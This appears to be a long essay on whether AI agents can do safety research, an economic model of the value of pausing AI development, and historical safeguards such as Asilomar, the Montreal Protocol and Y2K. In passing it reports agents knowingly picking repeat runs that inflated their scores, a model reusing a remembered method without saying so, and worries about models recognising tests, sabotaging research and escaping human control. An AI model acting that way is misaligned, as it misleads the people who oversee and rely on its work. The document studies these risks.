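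Newer models had probably seen the human paper in training, but this helped them less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the paper's method from memory, without mentioning that it had done so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method, but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. Their study covers a single invention, and they expect results to improve quickly.

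Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI a less defined job. They took the main questions of two unpublished papers and asked an AI agent to answer each in a paper good enough for a leading conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for use of the model and additional money for computing. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' papers. One question, how far people can control the personalities that language models take on, belongs to safety research. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was trained on.

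The authors gave the paper on personalities a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both of which mean rejection. The agents had begun with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on made-up or hand-picked examples. The agent working on personalities had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again, although both had more than half of their model budget left.

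The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast on this point had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent showed most of the same faults in judgement but found better data.

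Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the project's leaders are also known sceptics of runaway AI progress, as they acknowledge. They published the reviews, but released detailed logs for only one of the two projects because the human paper behind the other is not yet public. The scores were low enough that a mild bias would probably not have changed the verdicts, but the study provides little evidence about how a stronger model would do.

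Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, which may be partly because the tasks differed. Epoch's agents had a score to beat and could raise their own by repeating a run. Kirgis's agents had to satisfy a reviewer who read their whole argument, so a lucky run would have helped them less.

Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had many models compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the rest, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. Much ordinary AI research relies on such scores. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended questions. If little of it does, AI could speed up that progress while doing much less for safety.

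### Why mathematics went faster

AI can have deep new ideas in at least some fields, and in mathematics it has gone far beyond small improvements to known methods. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

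A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. If 9,999 agents fail and one succeeds, the checking program rejects the failures and keeps the proof. People only need to confirm that it proves the statement they meant, without having to trust the agent that wrote it or judge its approach.

Part of safety research works in a similar way. If an agent claims that a certain question gets past a model's safeguards, anyone can check by asthe model that question. But if a thousand agents fail to get past the safeguards, there may still be a weakness that nobody has found, as there may be in a new encryption method. AI can therefore find weaknesses in safeguards much more easily than it can show that none are left.

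Other safety questions have answers that a program can score, but the score is a proxy for something else. One is whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents did better on this problem than human researchers. A program scored each attempt by how well the stronger model performed afterwards. Safety researchers worry about the situation where nobody can grade the stronger model's answers. A method that scores well in the experiment may fail there, and estimating that risk takes judgement.

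The hardest questions have no known answers to check results against. One is whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well when it believes nobody is watching. An agent told to improve a model's score on an honesty test might do so by making the model more honest or by teaching it to recognise the test. This worry has some basis in how current models behave, since Epoch's agents knowingly chose repeats that inflated their results.

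The mathematical results are good evidence that AI will soon do much of the safety work that programs can check. They are weaker evidence about the rest, where researchers must choose the question and decide what would count as an answer. Agents could improve quickly at that work too, but people would notice only if someone had already developed a way to detect the improvement.

### Preparations that keep their value

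The lowest-risk work to start now is work that will be useful whether AI or people do most of the later research. Evaluation methods qualify, because a reliable measure of whether a safeguard works gives large numbers of AI agents a well-defined problem to work on. It would also show when AI had become good enough to take over other parts of the research. This work is already late in one respect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Tests written for today's models may soon be too easy, but the skill of writing tests and the software for running them stay useful longer.

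Trusted ways of checking AI's research are just as useful, and they take time to build. AI reviewers are an obvious candidate, but *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on one AI reviewer alone. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft. Both final papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. To test this, researchers need a set of good and bad papers that experts have already judged and the reviewer has never seen.

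Such collections of questions become less useful over time. Epoch's test stopped measuring whether models could invent a method once newer models had learnt the human one from their training data. Researchers will therefore need a steady supply of new questions whose answers they know and have kept private. Each question that Kirgis and colleagues used had taken its human authors months to answer, so researchers could not produce many more with the same care if funding arrived only in the final year before deployment.

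The case for securing computing power early is less obvious. The agents in that study left most of their model budget unspent, so more money would not have fixed their papers. If agents learnt to use their budgets well, the amount of safety research would depend on how many agents safety teams could afford to run, and those teams would compete for chips with everyone else running agents. Buying chips years ahead still makes little sense while AI work gets cheaper so quickly. An agreement that reserves a share of a company's future computing power for safety would keep its value better, and it is probably easier to get before everyone wants the same chips.

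Safety researchers outside the companies may have the money and the chips but still lack access to the models that would do the research fastest. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, for example, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test the company's strongest model and had to ask for special access. Negotiating permission takes time, and extra staff can do little to speed it up.

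Training people to choose good research questions and notice when there is too little evidence has to begin well before the need is obvious, because these skills take years to learn. They will probably stay useful longer than the ability to run experiments, which agents already do well, though nobody knows how much longer. AISI reports that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, even where AI proposes and tests its own ideas.

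These people would be useful even if AI did nearly all the research, because companies and governments would still have to decide which results to act on. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because a careful review takes an expert days. If AI systems produced a thousand safety papers a week and each took five days to review, the reviews would occupy a thousand experts full time.

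## Putting a number on a month of extra time

An extra month before a dangerous AI system exists gives researchers time to make it safer, but people also spend that month exposed to the AI they already have. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan measures both effects on the same scale and uses the result to compare several ways of slowing AI down.

### Proposals to slow AI down

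Most of those ideas come from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose *How to pace the US frontier* suggests four measures to the American government. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies stop training better models and use all their computing power to serve customers. Another sets minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of that research, so a company that passed off ordinary AI development as safety research would be giving it away to competitors.

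The group also proposed a lag, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research, and a risk cap. Its example cap would allow each company to create at most a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. The group thought a cap was the best measure in principle but hard to run well. It also noted that this example is lax compared with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight-hours.

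Amodei's plan from September 2026 begins with outside evaluators who have much the same access to a company as its employees do. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, and governments would try to reach an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but called for a legal speed limit, under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.

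In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, uses the organization's forecasting model to estimate the effect of the waiting period. It would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has begun a 14-day version as an experiment, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if it stayed in force. Postponing one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research would continue. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, and believes that making the risk very small would take many years.

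### State hazard and step hazard

Gan models the period from when AI can do all of software engineering to when it beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. A single company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between research on stronger models (50 per cent), safety research (5 per cent) and customers (45 per cent). Progress is slow for the first year but accelerates as better models speed up the research, and half of the total gain in capability comes in the last three months.

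In this model, a catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Adding up its hazard, or monthly chance, over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, so the probability is about 11 per cent.

Part of the danger is *state hazard*, which comes from having a model of a given capability in use. It grows every month because the model keeps getting new chances to act against its developers' intentions. The other part is *step hazard*, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far the company advances, not on how long that takes. The distinction goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

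Suppose the step to a new generation of models adds 0.2 to the cumulative hazard, and the models in use in the meantime add 0.02 a month. If the step takes ten months, the total is 0.4, a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it takes twenty months, the total is 0.6, or 45 per cent. Going slowly therefore raises the risk unless people use the extra time to reduce it.

In Gan's model, researchers reduce both kinds of hazard by building up a stock of safety knowledge, S, which multiplies each hazard by e^(−S). What they learn from an early AI model also protects people from later ones.

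### The value of a month

Suppose the company stops development for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done. Let m be the safety knowledge it gains in that month, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the state hazard of the model it already has. The new knowledge multiplies all later hazard by e^(−m), which is close to 1 − m when m is small, so it removes about mA. The month of waiting adds about w. The value of the month, v, is the difference:

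v = mA − w

At the start of the 18 months, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The value of m is 0.0861, so a month of safety research removes about 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. The first model is weak, so w is only 0.00235. An extra month is worth 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent.

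A 12-month pause at the start multiplies the later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.0861), or 0.356, reducing it to 0.493. The year of waiting adds 0.018, for a total hazard of 0.511. This corresponds to a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the pause lowers the risk by an average of about 3 percentage points per month.

The model assumes the fall from 75 to 40 per cent, and Gan worked backwards from it to find m. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, as are the 18 months and the estimate that the United States could delay for about a year before China caught up. The group gave the probabilities "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain. Its 40 per cent figure was for a well-run risk cap, which Gan represented as a 12-month pause at the start. If the group had said 60 per cent, the same method would give an m of 0.037, and the first month would be worth only 0.048.

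### Why the value falls

The table applies the formula to pauses that start later. Its last column shows how productive safety research must be for a short pause to break even, as a share of the productivity Gan assumes.

| Start of the pause | Hazard ahead (A) | Hazard of waiting (w) | Value of a month (v) | Productivity needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 2% |
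| Month 6 | 1.344 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 4% |
| Month 12 | 1.229 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 17% |
| Month 15 | 1.048 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 57% |
| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 321% |

The value of an extra month turns negative just before month 16. By then the company has a dangerous model in use, so waiting adds risk, and there is less hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. Pausing for a month at month 17 would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 78 per cent.

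These figures assume that safety research keeps its usual 5 per cent of computing power during the pause. If the company also moves the power it normally uses to build stronger models into safety research, it learns about twice as fast, and a pause is worthwhile until month 16.7. If all the power goes to customers, the company learns half as fast as usual, mostly from watching its models in use, and a pause is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

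The drop at the end comes from assuming that the danger is over after 18 months, perhaps because an AI that people still control by then can help make its successors safe. If the danger continues, A stays larger until the end, and knowledge gained late is worth more.

### When it pays to wait

The AI Futures Project reaches the opposite conclusion about timing. It criticises fixed shares of computing power because they add most of the extra time while AI is still fairly weak, which it calls "the opposite of what we want". It argues that going too fast is most dangerous late in the process, when smarter AI systems can also help with safety research. According to Gan, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) likewise finds that a later pause can be worth more.

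To test this, Gan assumed that safety research became three times as productive by the end of the period, and that early knowledge faded until only half of it applied to the final models. The table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause in which the company switches from research on stronger models to safety research. Without the pause, the risk is 75 per cent.

| Productivity at the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
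|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

The best time to start the pause shifts much later only if research becomes more productive over time and early knowledge also fades. Even then, waiting lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points. At month 9.2, research is about a fifth more productive than at the start, and less of the new knowledge fades before the final models arrive, so a pause begun then produces about 39 per cent more knowledge that is still useful at the end. After month 9.2, the danger of waiting grows faster than the benefit.

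The result depends partly on how long the whole period lasts. If it lasts 36 months instead of 18, fading alone moves the best start to month 21, but the gain is only about 1 percentage point. With both changes, the best start is month 26 and the gain is about 6 points.

Amodei's view that a pause made little sense in 2023 fits this pattern. If safety research on 2023 models taught little, and most of that did not apply to later models, it was right to wait before slowing down. The same reasoning favours slowing down now only if current models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Amodei believes they do, while in Gan's model the rate at which lessons stop applying is an assumption.

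### If safety research achieves less

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, as Gan acknowledges. If the risk at full speed stays at 75 per cent but research is half as productive as assumed, a 12-month pause at the start leaves a risk of 57 per cent instead of 40. At a quarter of the assumed productivity it leaves 67 per cent, and at a tenth, 72 per cent. If research achieves nothing, the formula gives 76 per cent, slightly higher than the risk without a pause.

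An early pause is therefore a fairly safe bet within the model. At the start, safety research needs to be only 2 per cent as productive as assumed for a month's pause to break even, because the first model adds so little danger. By month 15, it needs to be 57 per cent as productive. Someone who doubts that safety research works therefore has much more reason to oppose a late pause than an early one.

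Doubts about the 75 per cent figure matter less for the timing. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 per cent. A lower starting risk shrinks A and w by the same proportion, so v changes sign at the same date, but the benefit is smaller. If the risk at full speed is 10 per cent, a month's pause at the start lowers it by about 0.8 percentage points instead of 3.

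Productivity also changes which measure works best. In the next table, each measure delays progress by up to a year, and the figures show the risk that remains.

| Measure | Research as productive as assumed | Research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 16% | 60% |
| Pause, with freed computing power used for safety research | 20% | 54% |
| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | 63% | 69% |
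| Monthly risk cap | 65% | over 99% |
| Lag on the models used for AI research | 68% | 87% |

The two measures that move a lot of computing power into safety research early do far better than the other three. A pause without safety research wastes most of the extra time. The lag slows development mainly near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project also intends the lag to stop advanced models from sabotaging AI research. Gan's model doesn't include sabotage, so the lag may do more good than the table indicates.

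The cap does badly because the simulated company carries on at full speed until the cap stops it, at around month 13, and only then moves computing power into safety research. If that research is weak, the company spends a long time just below the cap with a dangerous model in use. The cap in Gan's main scenario is 4.92 per cent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. Over 60 months, the combined rate adds up to a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe.

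A company that prepares early can meet the same cap with much less risk. In Gan's plan, the company uses all its computing power for safety research in the first year, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it can follow that path with an eighth of its power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. Even if research is only 69 per cent as productive as assumed, this leaves a risk of 8 per cent. But customers get nothing for 30 months, which few companies would accept.

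If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the cap and the one-year limit on delay. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it almost six times. At the assumed productivity, with all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes about 17. The company has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay, and 17 months is about 57 per cent of that.

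The AI Futures Project worried that a cap might reward companies for keeping near-term risk low without giving them enough reason to do long-term safety research. Gan's figures support that worry. A government that wants a cap should probably combine it with a minimum share for safety research from the start, since a cap alone wouldn't force companies to do anything until late. Lifland says that by December 2026 the group considered a cap the wrong measure for the time being and preferred limits on the computing power companies use for AI research.

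### Spending on safety early without slowing down

A company can also do more safety research early without delaying anything, by diverting computing power from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates the best way to do this if customers can lose up to 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would otherwise receive over the 18 months, which is equivalent to about two months of average service.

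If the company raises safety research from 5 to 14.8 per cent of its computing power and keeps it there, the risk falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If it instead starts with more than a third and returns to 5 per cent by about month 15, the risk falls to 51 per cent. Customers lose the same amount under both plans, and neither plan changes any date in AI development, so the better timing alone lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the early plan lowers it to 14 per cent.

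Early safety research takes little away from customers because the company has less computing power then and its models are less useful. The same share of its computing power would provide much more valuable services a year later. Knowledge gained early also helps reduce nearly all of the danger. Safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the period for it to make sense to shift the spending towards the end, and even then it might not.

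The calculation assumes that someone can tell safety research from other AI research. The AI Futures Project expects most projects to mix the two, so it wants companies to publish the results. When safety work also speeds up AI development, a plan that looked best in advance can turn out several percentage points worse than the best plan in hindsight.

### Models that favour speed or gradual adoption

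Other economists reach different conclusions because they assume different things about what happens while people wait. In Gan's summary, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) show that faster technological progress can lower total risk when standing still is itself dangerous. In the formula, this means w is large compared with mA, as in the earlier example of a step that takes ten or twenty months and in the last two months of Gan's scenario. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner study how fast technology as a whole advances, while Gan lets a regulator shift effort from making AI stronger to making it safer. Their argument is therefore stronger against a pause that does nothing for safety than against one that funds research.

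Faster progress can also help after a pause. The formula assumes that the company resumes at its old speed, but companies would probably keep buying chips while they waited. The extra computing power would then get the company through the dangerous stages faster. With this speedup, a year's pause at the start of Gan's simulation lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything from it. If the pause starts after about month 13, the danger of waiting outweighs this benefit.

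That result depends on step hazard being the same at any speed. If hurried training is more dangerous, the rush after a pause could make things worse. Bostrom lists the build-up of unused computing power during a pause as one way a pause can backfire, and the AI Futures Project fears it most after a long international agreement breaks down. Chips used to serve customers during the pause add to the problem, because a company could move them back to research afterwards.

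Two further models differ in how people find out about a technology's harms. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model (2024), society learns about the risks as time passes, and gradual adoption is best. In Joshua Gans's model (2025), people learn by using the technology. This generally favours faster adoption, because waiting another year reveals little about how a product fails if nobody uses it.

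Both can be right about AI, because AI can be deployed in more than one way. Releasing a model to customers can reveal faults that the developer's tests missed, and a pause in training stronger models does not stop that learning. Half of the usual safety learning in Gan's model needs no dedicated computing power, and some of it comes from studying models in use. Learning from use works less well for a catastrophe that happens only once, because nobody can correct the mistake afterwards.

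Delaying a model's public release and delaying its use in AI research therefore have different effects. A company that delays release gives up information customers could provide. Amodei's waiting period would let customers use a model before the company is allowed to use it to develop stronger ones, so the company could find some of the model's faults first. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which leaves little time to find them.

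## Historical safeguards that came early or just in time

Gan's results depend on a guess about how much danger a month of safety research removes. Older technologies provide firmer evidence, because decades have passed since people first tried to make them safe. But the absence of a disaster doesn't show whether a safeguard worked or the danger never existed.

### Why success is hard to see

When the first astronauts returned from the Moon in July 1969, NASA quarantined them for three weeks in case they had brought back dangerous microbes. Nobody caught anything, because the Moon has no life, and NASA dropped the practice in 1971. The quarantine might not have worked anyway, since the recovery team had opened the capsule at sea. Someone who knew only that no epidemic followed could have wrongly credited the quarantine with preventing one.

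The value of a safeguard is the harm that would have occurred without it, minus the harm that did occur, minus the cost of the safeguard. Researchers can't observe the first quantity, but they can estimate it by building a model or by finding a country, company or machine that went without protection. Models can leave out how people would have reacted, and the unprotected case may differ in other ways.

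People also remember dramatic cases better than dull ones, which biases the historical record. Suppose governments adopt 100 early safeguards, of which 20 prevent serious harm, 20 do serious damage and 60 are cheap and unnecessary. If historians write about half of the dramatic cases and one in twenty of the dull ones, their books will contain ten successes, ten failures and three cases that made little difference. A reader would conclude that 43 per cent of early safeguards prevent serious harm and another 43 per cent do serious damage, when the true figure for each is 20 per cent.

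Technologies that governments considered and then gave up are also easy to miss. During the Cold War the United States abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft and weapons for scattering radioactive dust, and few people now remember either. Even when the records survive, it is often unclear whether a government gave up a technology because of danger, cost or politics. The well-known cases can therefore show how safeguards adopted early succeed or fail, but not how often they do.

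### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. They usually put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to use DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 a colleague asked what would happen if the altered bacteria infected people, and Berg put off the experiment.

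In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold back from giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and from joining animal virus DNA to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They ranked experiments by estimated risk and matched each rank to precautions, from ordinary laboratory care to sealed rooms. They also wanted bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred a strain that needed a nutrient scarce in the human gut and that died on contact with bile. Some participants had expected such a strain within weeks, but it took more than a year.

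The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this plan in June 1976 and banned a few kinds of experiment. Researchers then tested the danger by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The mice rarely became infected, although a tiny dose of the virus alone would have infected them. NIH began to relax its rules in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than ordinary care.

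The moratorium held up a few types of experiment for about seven months. The guidelines disrupted research more, because few laboratories were secure enough for the work that NIH ranked as most dangerous. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, for a single experiment, which failed. The company Genentech won the race by building the gene chemically, which let it avoid the strictest rules on human DNA.

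The early start probably prevented little or no disease, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon regretted it. His verdict seems too harsh, because nobody knew in 1974 how dangerous the bacteria were, the field had no products to delay, and the pause gave researchers time to find out. The guidelines may also have prevented a law, which would have been much harder to relax as the evidence came in. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none, partly because NIH already had rules.

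Deployment here meant use inside laboratories, and only a few laboratories could do the work in 1974. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main method, signed the letter, and Cohen asked laboratories that wanted his material to promise not to use it for certain risky experiments. Most of the American scientists depended on one funder, and nobody had yet built a company on the technique (Genentech opened in 1976). Berg argued in 2008 that a similar agreement would be harder to reach now that so many biologists work for companies.

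Asilomar could not bind everyone, even though the field was small. Soviet scientists attended while their government was building up a secret biological weapons programme, which later used the techniques discussed there. The participants had agreed to discuss accidents but not deliberate misuse.

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. Because CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, they were safe to use in fridges and spray cans. They also last long enough to drift upwards, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

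The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. The treaty came after CFCs were already in wide use, but before most of the damage had occurred.

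Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals was unregulated and grew by 3 per cent a year. Their model linked chemistry, sunlight and air movements, so a loss of ozone could cool the upper atmosphere and change the winds, which in turn affected the ozone. Compared with 1980, the simulated world lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065.

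Ozone levels in the lower part of the ozone layer over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell to almost nothing within five years because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled at northern middle latitudes. Anyone in that world who judged the danger by tropical ozone levels in 2050 would have seen little reason to hurry.

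Young, Harper and colleagues (2021), in *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, simulated what the extra ultraviolet radiation would have done to plants without the treaty. They compared a world where ozone-depleting chemicals stayed at 1960 levels, the actual world, and one where the chemicals increased by 3 per cent a year until 2100. Without the treaty, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how strongly the radiation slows plant growth. That carbon would have been in the air as carbon dioxide instead, adding 0.5 to 1 degree of warming. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total at 2.5 degrees, because CFCs are also greenhouse gases and would have added another 1.7.

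These simulations probably overstate what the treaty achieved. As the science magazine Eos points out, the study of plants assumes that people never notice the harm, even when it becomes obvious in the 2040s. The study also assumes that all plants suffer alike. If production grew 3 per cent a year, nearly 60 per cent of all production between 1987 and 2065 would come after 2040, when governments would surely have been trying to stop it. A fairer comparison is with a treaty adopted some years later.

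Even a ten-year delay in banning CFCs would have been serious. Producers would have made a total of almost twelve times their 1987 output in that decade. Some CFCs stay in the air for about a century, and nobody has a practical way to remove them, so after a later ban they would have decayed just as slowly from a higher starting level.

The first treaty was also too weak. According to *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, a guide from NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency, it required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by 1998 and a freeze on halons, which people use in fire extinguishers. Halving emissions was not enough to stop the gases building up. Suppose the air holds 20 units of a gas, emissions add 1 unit a year, and 1 per cent of the gas breaks down each year. The total grows by 0.8 units a year, and would still grow by 0.3 if emissions were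 halved. Emissions would have to fall by 80 per cent to stop the growth.

In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out the most damaging chemicals by 2000 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones. At Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. The Copenhagen terms were the first under which projections showed a long-term fall in chlorine and bromine. The treaty made such changes fairly easy because a two-thirds vote could tighten the limits on a listed chemical without ratification by every country, though adding a new chemical did require ratification.

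Better evidence and new substitutes both helped bring about the stricter terms. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. The first replacements, HCFCs, do 88 to 98 per cent less damage to ozone than the same amount of CFC-11, a common CFC. The next replacements, HFCs, do no damage to ozone but are strong greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut those as well.

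Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by almost 80 per cent between 1987 and 2022. NOAA expects chlorine and bromine to return to their 1980 level around 2066. Ending all remaining emissions in 2023 would have brought that date forward by only about a decade, because so much of the gas was already in the air. The Montreal Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, and researchers at MIT found that recovery would come in 2073 if 3.6 per cent of this material keeps leaking, compared with 2065 if none does.

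The size of the ozone hole in a single year can hide all of this and make the treaty appear to be failing. NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the air cold. The hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, and it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much of these ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

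### The year 2000 bug

To save memory, programmers used to store years as two digits. On 1 January 2000 such a program would read the year as 00 and might calculate that a pensioner born in 1935 was minus 35 years old. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in 1971, but most organisations began repairs only in the mid-1990s. The consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the American government estimated the US cost at about $100 billion.

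Nobody could move the year 2000 deadline, so organisations repaired their most important systems first. American federal agencies listed about 6,400 critical systems and had 92 per cent of them ready by the end of March 1999, which left nine months for the rest and for testing.

Working in order of importance makes a late start much less harmful. For example, a company that can repair two systems a month needs 50 months to repair 100. If it starts 20 months before the deadline, it can repair only 40. But if those 40 account for 90 per cent of the possible damage, it still prevents that 90 per cent. Repairing the systems in alphabetical order would prevent about 40 per cent.

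Programmers also left two-digit years in place and had the program treat, say, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, which was often far quicker than rewriting every stored date. Some programs with that cutoff failed in January 2020, after their owners had forgotten about it.

The night passed quietly. The United States lost the use of some spy satellite images for a few days. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome before staff discovered the error in May.

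Countries such as Italy and South Korea started late or spent relatively little on preparing for the Y2K bug, and they too had few serious problems. Many small businesses in richer countries did nothing. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the spending was wasted, and that organisations could have waited and fixed most faults as they appeared.

Defenders of the repairs replied that countries that spent less also relied less on old computer systems. They had bought much of their software from foreign suppliers, who had already repaired it at other customers' expense. Countries that started late could also read earlier test results, which showed that the clocks in lifts and other machines were rarely a problem. These explanations are plausible, but a comparison of repaired and unrepaired copies of the same program would make them more convincing.

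Some programs had to process dates in 2000 before that year arrived. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of tills that kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Lenders and insurers, who calculate years ahead, had found similar errors even earlier. These failures show that at least some unrepaired systems would have broken down.

The critics are probably right to doubt the value of the last part of the spending, but wrong to doubt the value of the first. If a small firm with two new computers had a quiet January, that is a reason to doubt that checking them was worthwhile, but it is little evidence about a bank whose software dated from the 1970s. Italy's experience also doesn't show what would have happened if every country had started as late, because nobody would then have had repaired software to sell or test results to share.

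### The red flag law

In 1865 the only horseless vehicles on British roads were steam engines, some of which weighed 14 tons. They frightened horses, and people had died in accidents. The Locomotive Act of that year limited them to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each needed a crew of three, and someone had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The railways and the carriage trade also lobbied for strict limits because they did not want the competition.

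The Act treated all self-propelled road vehicles alike, so British law put the petrol car Karl Benz patented in 1886 in the same class as a traction engine, even though it weighed far less than a ton. Parliament had dropped the flag requirement in 1878 but still required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle. In 1896 it exempted vehicles under three tons from the old rules and raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

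The Act can have held back the petrol car for about ten years at most. Writers often blame it for a thirty-year delay that cost Britain its lead in making cars, but nobody had a practical petrol car to sell for the first twenty of those years. The Act may have done more harm to light steam carriages, though it is unclear how many people would have bought them.

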